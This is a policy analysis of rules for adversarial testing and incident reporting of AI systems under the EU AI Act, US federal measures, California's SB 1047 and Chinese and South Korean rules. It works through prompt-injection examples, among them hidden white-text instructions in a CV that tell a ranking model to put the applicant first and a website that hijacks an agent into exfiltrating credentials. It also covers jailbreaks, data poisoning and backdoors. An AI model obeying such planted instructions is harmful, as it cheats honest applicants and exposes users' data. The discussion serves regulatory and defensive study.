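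General-purpose assistants are hard to classify because the same assistant can draft a poem or screen job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 that would treat such a system as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's other materials suggested such uses were feasible.

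If an employer turns an ordinary assistant into a recruitment tool, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the assistant's original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The original provider has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. In that case, the employer could probably test the assistant's resistance to attacks only with the access any customer has.

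Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues object that harm can also emerge from real-world interactions the provider did not foresee.

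Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that most providers may assess their own compliance. This procedure, called internal control, applies to every area in Annex III except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems may use it only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an organisation authorised by a member state, must assess the system. For products such as medical devices, the existing approval procedure includes the check.

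A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. National authorities can also order a dangerous system off the market.

### A CV with hidden instructions

Suppose a company sells software that uses a language model to rank job applications. One applicant adds a line to his CV, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to rank him first. The model reads this line even though the recruiter can't see it.

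Article 15 probably covers an instruction hidden in a CV to change how an AI system ranks the applicant. The applicant may send a CV but has no permission to alter the ranking, and the hidden line is an input designed to make the model err. Nolte and colleagues suggest that a weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear in a version of the system that followed fixed, human-written rules. A simple keyword counter would not act on the hidden instruction, so this weakness is AI-specific. The counter would still count hidden keywords, so they exploit an ordinary vulnerability. The provider must protect the system against them too, but under the general duty at the start of paragraph 5.

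The provider then has to decide what else to test. If the software learns from recruiters' choices, someone could poison it with fake applications. Someone may also have tampered with the language model before the provider bought it. A recruiter might use a jailbreak to get the software to rank people by age. Paragraph 5 fits this case poorly because the recruiter is an authorised user. Article 9 fits better because it requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse. Neither article sets a minimum number of attacks or specifies how skilled the testers must be.

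Say the provider tries the white-letter attack on 300 CVs from unqualified candidates and six reach the shortlist, an attack success rate of 2%. If ten applicants for each vacancy use the trick, and each has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.183,

or about 18%. The provider can call 2% a low rate. A qualified applicant who missed out can reply that almost one shortlist in five includes someone who cheated. The sample is also small. Six successes in 300 are compatible with a true rate of anywhere between about 0.7% and 4.3%, at 95% confidence, and at 4.3% the trick would work for about 36% of vacancies.

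Article 9 requires the provider to set a threshold before testing but doesn't specify what it should be. The provider could choose 5% and pass. It could also count an attack as successful only if the cheat comes first, which would make the result look even better. The text doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks to the software, as CAISI's red-teamers did.

More protection can also harm applicants. A filter that deletes all text that a human reader can't see would stop the white letters, but it could damage applications from blind candidates, because documents made for screen readers often contain hidden descriptions. Article 9 calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures and leaves the provider to find it.

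Nobody outside the company has to approve these choices before the software goes on sale. The provider records them in technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years and show to an authority on request.

A company that sells cameras to pick out wanted people at a border would face a stricter check, because this is remote biometric identification. Without harmonised standards to follow, the company couldn't assess its own system. If the system were meant for immigration authorities, the national market surveillance authority would assess it instead of a notified body. An automatic passport gate only compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport. The Act excludes such one-to-one verification from its biometric category and the verification of travel documents from its border-control category. A fraudster can blend two faces into one passport photo so that both people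 can use it, but the gate falls under these exclusions, so Article 15 probably doesn't oblige its maker to test for that.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they happened. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms that the Act lists. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within these limits:

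| Harm | Latest report after learning of the incident |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law across several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and fill in the details later. It must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

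The hidden CV instruction would rarely lead to a report. If it gets an unqualified applicant shortlisted, it is doubtful that anyone has breached a fundamental-rights duty. If the recruiter notices the white text in time, no harm follows and no report is due, because the definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, unlike the American rules for medical devices. But if someone poisoned the software so that it ranked women lower, the result could be unlawful discrimination, and the provider would have 15 days to report it.

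For medical devices, the AI Act limits reports under Article 73 to breaches of fundamental-rights duties, because EU device law has its own reporting rules for deaths and injuries. If an altered scan harmed a patient, an authority would therefore normally learn of it through device law.

The Act's fines also apply less clearly to breaches of Article 73 than to breaches of Article 15. The list of breaches that can bring a €15 million fine includes the provider's general obligations but not incident reporting, so the penalty for a missed report may depend on national rules. Article 73 does not appear to be in the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are on hold, so providers most likely have nothing to report before December 2027.

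### From legal text to technical checks

Two groups of researchers have tried to turn the Act's requirements into a form engineers could work through. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations, using words such as "shall" as markers. They removed 24 that were permissions, applied to somebody else or added no duty of their own, which left 87. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then classified each one, and a vote weighted by their confidence decided the final label.

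Only 27 of the 87 requirements, or 31%, directly addressed risks specific to AI. Another 40 were about processes and 20 about documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were about process, while six of the eight in Article 15 addressed AI risks. The researchers also listed 40 sources of risk that the articles address. The list names attacks such as data poisoning but omits changes in the data a system receives after training, a common cause of accidental failure.

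These proportions depend on judgement. The raters agreed least about which requirements address AI risks, and all four worked at the same institution, so lawyers might have classified the requirements differently. The number of obligations is also a poor measure of the work involved. One sentence in Article 9 could require months of testing, while another in Article 13 requires the provider to state its contact details.

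Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, asked what an assessor should check. They grouped the Act's duties under 11 headings, seven from the 2019 ethics guidelines and four for administrative duties such as record keeping. Under each heading they listed methods and marked them as either controls, which examine how an organisation works, or tests, which examine how a system behaves.

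Buscemi and colleagues map seven methods to technical robustness and safety, from stress tests to backup components, but only red-teaming addresses attacks. The assessor is to check whether the provider has conducted adversarial testing. The CV company could satisfy that check with 300 CVs or with three, and with almost any result. Buscemi and colleagues present their mapping as a reusable starting point rather than a complete one. For attacks, the provider most needs to know how hard to try and when to stop, and the mapping doesn't specify either.

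### Agents and the list of attacks

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the attacks named in paragraph 5 are "not well-suited to AI agents". Data poisoning and adversarial examples involve tampering at a particular point, either during training or when an input arrives. Someone who hijacks an agent may instead make it carry out a series of steps that each look harmless. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's credentials and code and send them out.

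The criticism applies more to the list of attacks in paragraph 5 than to the duty itself. The paragraph's opening sentence covers any attempt by an outsider to alter a system's outputs through a vulnerability. Hidden instructions on a website also fit the listed category of inputs that make a model err, and Nolte and colleagues read the list as non-exhaustive. But a provider that follows the list might test whether single inputs fool the model and never check what the agent does over the next fifty steps.

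Failure is also harder to define for an agent. A classifier's answer is right or wrong, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent allocating scarce housing assistance may have no single correct answer, so its accuracy can't serve as a baseline. It also isn't always clear who counts as an attacker. When Anthropic let its Claude model run a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, customers manipulated the agent, which lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Those customers don't easily fit the term "unauthorised third parties". Unlike a vending machine, an agent that handles benefit claims could be a high-risk system, and its users would have stronger reasons to manipulate it.

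The deployer chooses an agent's tools and permissions, but the Act requires less of deployers than of providers. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs, but they have no explicit duty to limit what an agent can access. A provider could include such limits in its instructions, and the deployer would then have to follow them.

### The unfinished standards

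The Act's drafters left the technical detail to harmonised standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies that work together, to write them by 30 April 2025, but they missed that deadline. In mid-2026 the standard furthest along was EN 18286, on quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the formal vote on it closed on 11 June and publication was planned for August. It covers how a provider should organise its compliance work, which is useful to the CV company but won't help it choose a threshold.

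The standard that might help is prEN 18282, a draft on cybersecurity. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date, more than twenty months after the original deadline. The draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately meets a goal related to a vulnerability. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, it covers cybersecurity specific to AI but not conventional cybersecurity. A provider would therefore need other guidance for stolen passwords or an unpatched server.

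A separate draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, covers accidental failures, so the standards keep the division between paragraphs 4 and 5. A risk management draft also went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). By June 2026 none of these standards had harmonised status.

The finished standards may still not give the CV company the number it is looking for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the accuracy standard to describe how to choose and document metrics but leave the acceptable level to providers and, ultimately, enforcement authorities. Tamponi and colleagues object to standards that try to cover every sector at once. They propose general standards for shared terms and principles, specific ones for each field, and a public repository where providers could add new test methods as attacks change. The repository would keep up with new attacks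 better than a document that takes years to revise, but providers would have to be willing to share what they learned.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has already completed one security standard for AI, EN 304 223, which it published in late 2025. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) summarises it. Under the standard, developers must test a system's security before release, and operators must test it again before using it. The tests should cover manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. Developers must also publish a policy for outsiders who want to report vulnerabilities, and treat a major update much like a new release.

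Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells this kind of testing, so he has an interest in its spread. He acknowledges that the standard isn't a legal requirement, though he expects it to influence audits and public purchasing. Unlike a harmonised standard, the standard doesn't give a presumption of compliance with Article 15. The CV company could use it to plan its tests, and an authority might accept the results as evidence.

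### The 2026 postponement

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, its main argument was that the standards were late. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates, so companies at least know when they must be ready. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the Council's reasons as legal certainty, more uniform application of the rules and a more competitive Union.

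Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, systems in the Annex III areas must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

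Besides changing the date for machinery, the legislators moved it into the same group as cars, where most of the Act doesn't apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, and these requirements should apply by August 2028. A robot arm should therefore have to meet much the same requirements, provided the Commission finishes on time.

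Critics said the delay would leave people unprotected while companies and public bodies kept using the systems that had prompted the law. In November 2025 more than a hundred civil-society groups and trade unions campaigned against the Commission's wider plans to loosen its digital rules, which included the AI proposal. The EU's data-protection authorities supported simpler rules but expressed concern in January 2026 about postponing the high-risk duties, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some of them.

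The case for waiting is strongest for small providers. Without a standard, they would have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" means, and could learn years later that an authority disagreed. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain, the essential requirements in EU product law should be precise enough for providers and authorities to judge compliance even when no standard exists. If nobody could apply Article 15 in August 2026 without a standard, its wording is part of the problem, and a later date doesn't change that wording. Even under the new timetable, if the cybersecurity standard appears in January 2027, providers of Annex III systems will have less than 11 months to apply it, and the Commission must still decide whether to cite it.

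The Act's rule on older systems prolongs the delay's effect. A system already on the market when the duties begin doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before the duties begin also exempts later units of the same type. The CV company could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 15. It would also have a reason to avoid major redesigns, including any that would make the software harder to attack.

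## The first American attempts to require testing, 2023 to January 2025

An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further and required them to run tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### The companies' own promises

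In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have their own staff and outside experts test major new models before release. The tests were to cover risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Eight more companies joined in September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

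Under both sets of promises, each company chose its own tests and limits, and no authority could fine it merely for breaking a promise. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, the NIST unit later renamed CAISI, access to new models before release.

### A duty to report tests

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its requirements for developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

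The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards. Companies had to report

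- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they were keeping them secure;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to improve them.

Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. Such a cluster could train a model at the main threshold in

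10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days, at its full theoretical speed. At 40% of that speed, it would need about a month.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI companies to share their test results, as Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported, but it did not require them to run the tests. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report the results of any tests it had conducted on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence events, and self-replication.

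Once NIST's guidance existed, companies would have to report how their models performed in "relevant" tests based on it. The order didn't explicitly require anyone to run those tests, though an official might have tried to argue that the reporting rule implied such a duty, since it assumed the tests had been run. The order also didn't set a pass mark, so a developer could report failures and release the model anyway.

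The order's coverage of adversarial attacks was also uneven. Companies had to describe how they protected their training process, which fairly naturally covers data poisoning. But a developer that had measured how often hidden instructions hijacked its email assistant probably did not have to report the figure at first, because the four interim subjects mostly concerned what a model could do or help people do, rather than how easily an attacker could redirect it.

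### The reporting rule of 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular reporting (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. The company would then have to answer the bureau's questions within 30 days. A separate survey would cover models trained on biological sequences.

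The bureau proposed the rule partly because of adversarial attacks. It argued that hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, and that the government could hardly rely on a model without knowing whether it could withstand them. But the proposed rule, like the order, required companies to report test results without requiring them to run tests. It might still have pushed some companies to test, since few would have wanted to tell the government every quarter that they had nothing to report. The public would not have seen the companies' answers, because the bureau planned to treat them as confidential.

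The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and would have had to answer. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed fewer than 10^26 operations. It estimated that answering would take 5,000 hours a year in total, about a quarter of the time NHTSA's crash reports take.

The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order the same day through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could try to use it the same way.

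### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He called it a "commonsense measure" that would codify commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power. It also applied to a company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) if this took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set the computing thresholds, but the cost thresholds would change only with inflation.

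The bill covered "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included equally severe damage caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime. An email assistant that leaked one company's correspondence because of a hidden instruction would fall far short of these thresholds. A jailbreak that produced precise instructions for an attack on the power grid could qualify if someone carried out the attack.

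Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled, which excluded copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to adopt a written safety and security protocol with a testing procedure, follow that protocol, publish a redacted copy and review it every year.

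The clearest testing duty applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail, as far as reasonably possible, for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The assessment duty also covered some internal use, so a developer would have had to assess an unreleased model before its engineers used it to write code.

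The bill left the developer to choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the acceptable success rate, subject to a duty of reasonable care. A court judging that care could compare the developer's protocol with those of its competitors. An independent auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer would sign an annual statement to the state attorney general.

Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. An incident would have counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because someone had stolen the model's weights, a critical safeguard had failed or the model had acted without a user's request. Unlike the EU AI Act and the American crash order, SB 1047 would have covered some near misses, in which nobody was hurt.

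Only the attorney general could sue for breaches of the safety duties. If a breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later breaches. For a model trained with $150 million of computing power, the maximum would be $15 million for the first breach and $45 million for each later one. A developer that skipped its tests without causing harm or an imminent threat would not face this penalty, but the attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply. The attorney general could also seek damages, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass their liability to customers.

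The bill protected employees who reported violations or dangerous models. It also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' models.

### The amendments

The legislature revised the bill repeatedly between March and August 2024, according to the version list in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*. Many of the last changes followed a July letter in which Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The table compares the final text with earlier versions.

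| Subject | Earlier versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | No minimum training cost at first | Training cost above $100 million |
| Fine-tuning by another company | No cost threshold at first | Above $10 million, the company becomes the responsible developer |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| False statements to the state | Penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
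| Main civil penalty | Available before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board within an existing agency |

The changes to the standard of care and the penalties made the bill much more like liability law. The duties to test, hire auditors and report incidents still applied before any harm occurred, but the largest penalties mostly depended on whether harm followed.

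### Supporters, opponents and the vote

The technology industry was more divided over the bill than the Los Angeles Times headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) suggests. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, supported it, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply with it. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not fully endorse it.

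OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Some prominent researchers did too, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who feared that it would hurt academic research and developers who publish their models for anyone to modify. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the bill would have stifled innovation and threatened the state's position as the global centre of AI (CalChamber (2024)).

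Members of Congress rarely intervene in state legislation, but on 15 August 2024 eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They objected that it would require companies to follow testing standards that did not yet exist, and that it focused on extreme scenarios and neglected existing harms such as deepfakes. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi announced her opposition the next day.

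The state legislature passed it anyway. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, gives the votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the following day. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The Senate vote exceeded that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 needed.

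### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". The state's power to adjust the computing thresholds would not have fully met this objection, because a model that cost less than $100 million to train would still have fallen outside the main definition.

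He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. The EU AI Act comes closer to meeting this objection because it focuses on intended use. Finally, he objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

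But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also accepted that California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

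### "Trust but verify"

Alongside the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails": Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June. Its lead writers were Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). The report does not argue for or against any particular bill.

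The report's motto is "trust but verify". It argues that policy should draw on developers' expertise, because they know most about their own models, but that outsiders need ways to check their claims. It cites the tobacco and energy industries, where companies held evidence of harm that the public lacked. For AI, it cites a 2024 index of major developers' openness, in which the average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for measures against them.

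Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers publish more about their safety practices, security and pre-release testing. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators "safe harbors". A researcher who jailbreaks a model to expose a weakness may be breaking the developer's terms of use, and a safe harbor would protect her from being banned or sued if she acted in good faith. The report also proposes a system for reporting harm after release, because even well-designed safety rules can't prevent every bad outcome.

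The report partly supports Newsom's concern about thresholds. It accepts that they are imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to be ready to change what they measure, as well as their values, as the technology changes. It does not propose a minimum level of resistance to attack or revive SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Wiener drew on the report's recommendations in SB 53, a narrower bill centred on transparency, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

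## Rules in China, South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and the United Kingdom, 2023 to 2026

China began requiring companies to assess the safety of their public chatbots more than a year before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. South Korea and Vietnam have since passed general AI laws that took effect in early 2026. Japan passed a law without penalties, and the United Kingdom still needs companies' consent to test their models.

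### China's assessment before release

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the mainland public a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt, however capable the model is. California's SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered some internal use.

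Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has applied this phrase to chatbots in general, although the wording suggests political platforms. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing. Officials review the company's documents and usually try out the model themselves before accepting a filing, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

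The measures never mention adversarial attacks. They mostly regulate what a model produces, and the reporting duty has the same focus. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model or otherwise correct it, and report to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with its service. The measures set no deadline and no minimum level of harm, so a jailbreak that produced banned text could require a report even if only one person read it. If a hidden instruction made an email assistant forward private mail, it is less clear that this article would require a report, because the assistant might not have generated any illegal content.

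Inspectors can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. The penalties come mainly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, the authorities can issue warnings and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the corrections or the case is serious.

### The numbers in the national standard

The measures don't specify how to carry out a security assessment. The most detailed method is in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out in full. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek.

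The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, discrimination by age or sex, disclosure of trade secrets and unreliable medical information. The provider writes its own "question banks" for testing and must update them at least once a month. The assessor draws questions from them at random.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum number drawn | Required result |
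|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing by blocking every sensitive word. The test questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as subjects like health and gender, and the model must answer nearly all of them. Chinese chatbot providers are given the score they need, whereas the European company with the CV software could choose its own pass mark.

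The score can still hide a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 questions may include as few as 50 on any one of the political or discrimination risks, such as promoting terrorism. A random draw of 1,000 would then contain about 25 of them. If a chatbot gave an unacceptable answer to all 25 and to nothing else, it would score

975 / 1,000 = 97.5%,

and pass easily. The refusal bank needs only 20 questions on each of these risks, so a draw of 300 might contain 12. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96% and pass again. The standard sets no minimum score for each risk. Officials who tried the model themselves might of course notice the gap.

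The test shows even less about how well a model resists a determined attacker, because the provider may leave jailbreaks out of its question bank. The standard also suggests using a question bank to improve the model and then retesting it, but it doesn't require new questions for the final assessment. A model could therefore do very well on questions it has trained on and badly on questions worded differently.

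The required refusal rate would also be a weak defence against persistent users. If a model answered 5% of forbidden questions and each attempt were independent, someone who asked 20 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The standard partly addresses this by requiring providers to announce and apply a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal requests. This limits the number of attempts, and because Chinese users generally have to register under their real identity, a suspended user can't easily open another account. But the provider chooses the limit, and a well-disguised jailbreak may get past the keywords, classifiers and similar tools it uses to detect illegal requests.

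### How an assessor checks for attacks

Two clauses in the standard deal with attackers directly. Providers must monitor what goes into the model to prevent "injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". They must also inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, and deal with any they find.

Assessors check both clauses by reading documents, without attempting an attack. For input attacks, they look for a monitoring system, a plan for detecting malicious inputs, and logs. For backdoors, they look for a technical plan and inspection records. The maker of an email assistant could therefore satisfy the assessor with a detection plan and logs, even if four in five hidden instructions still got through.

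Data poisoning could also escape the standard's checks on training data, which screen for banned content. A provider must not use a source if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, and after filtering, human checkers must find at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items acceptable. A poisoned document can consist of ordinary text plus a trigger phrase. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

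The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title can mean either safety or security. The drafters' own English title uses "security", but translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. That focus may explain why the standard's clauses on attacks are less detailed than its content tests.

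### How far a recommended standard binds

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. China's Standardization Law requires compliance with mandatory standards but only encourages the use of recommended ones, so a company doesn't break the law just by ignoring GB/T 45654. The size of the question banks and the 95% and 5% refusal rates have even less force than the 90% pass mark, because they are in an appendix marked "for reference" and the pass mark is in the main body.

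In practice, the standard gets much of its force from the filing process. The standard's introduction describes it as support for filing, testing and evaluation. A provider that scored 85% would have to persuade the officials handling its filing that this was good enough, so it has a strong reason to raise the score instead. The European CV company can judge its own compliance and start selling, but a chatbot provider in China has to wait for the officials.

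In a preface to the English translation, CSET doubts that the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition in the Chinese industry and how quickly companies release new models. The doubt seems more justified for backdoor inspections than for tests of a chatbot's answers. An official can put a few hundred questions to a chatbot in a day or two, but would need far more time and access to judge how well a company had inspected for backdoors.

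### AI and incidents in China's Cybersecurity Law

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. The new clause commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives companies no new duty to test anything, but it gives regulators a firmer statutory basis for later rules. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

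Separate measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents have applied in China since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident rated "relatively major" or worse within one hour, central government and Communist Party bodies within two, and ordinary network operators within four. These deadlines are far shorter than the EU AI Act's. An incident is rated at least "relatively major" if it leaks the personal data of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan.

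The rules cover AI services because these run on networks, and they apply to accidents as well as attacks. If a hidden instruction made an email assistant leak one office's correspondence, the incident would probably be too small to report. If the same flaw in a popular assistant exposed a million mailboxes, the operator would have to report it within hours.

### South Korea's duties without fines

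South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its strictest safety duties apply to "high-performance" AI. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), the draft decree under the Act set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same as in SB 1047. The Ministry of Science and ICT then said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, 2025). Computing power is not the only criterion, and officials said in January 2026 that no model yet met the definition.

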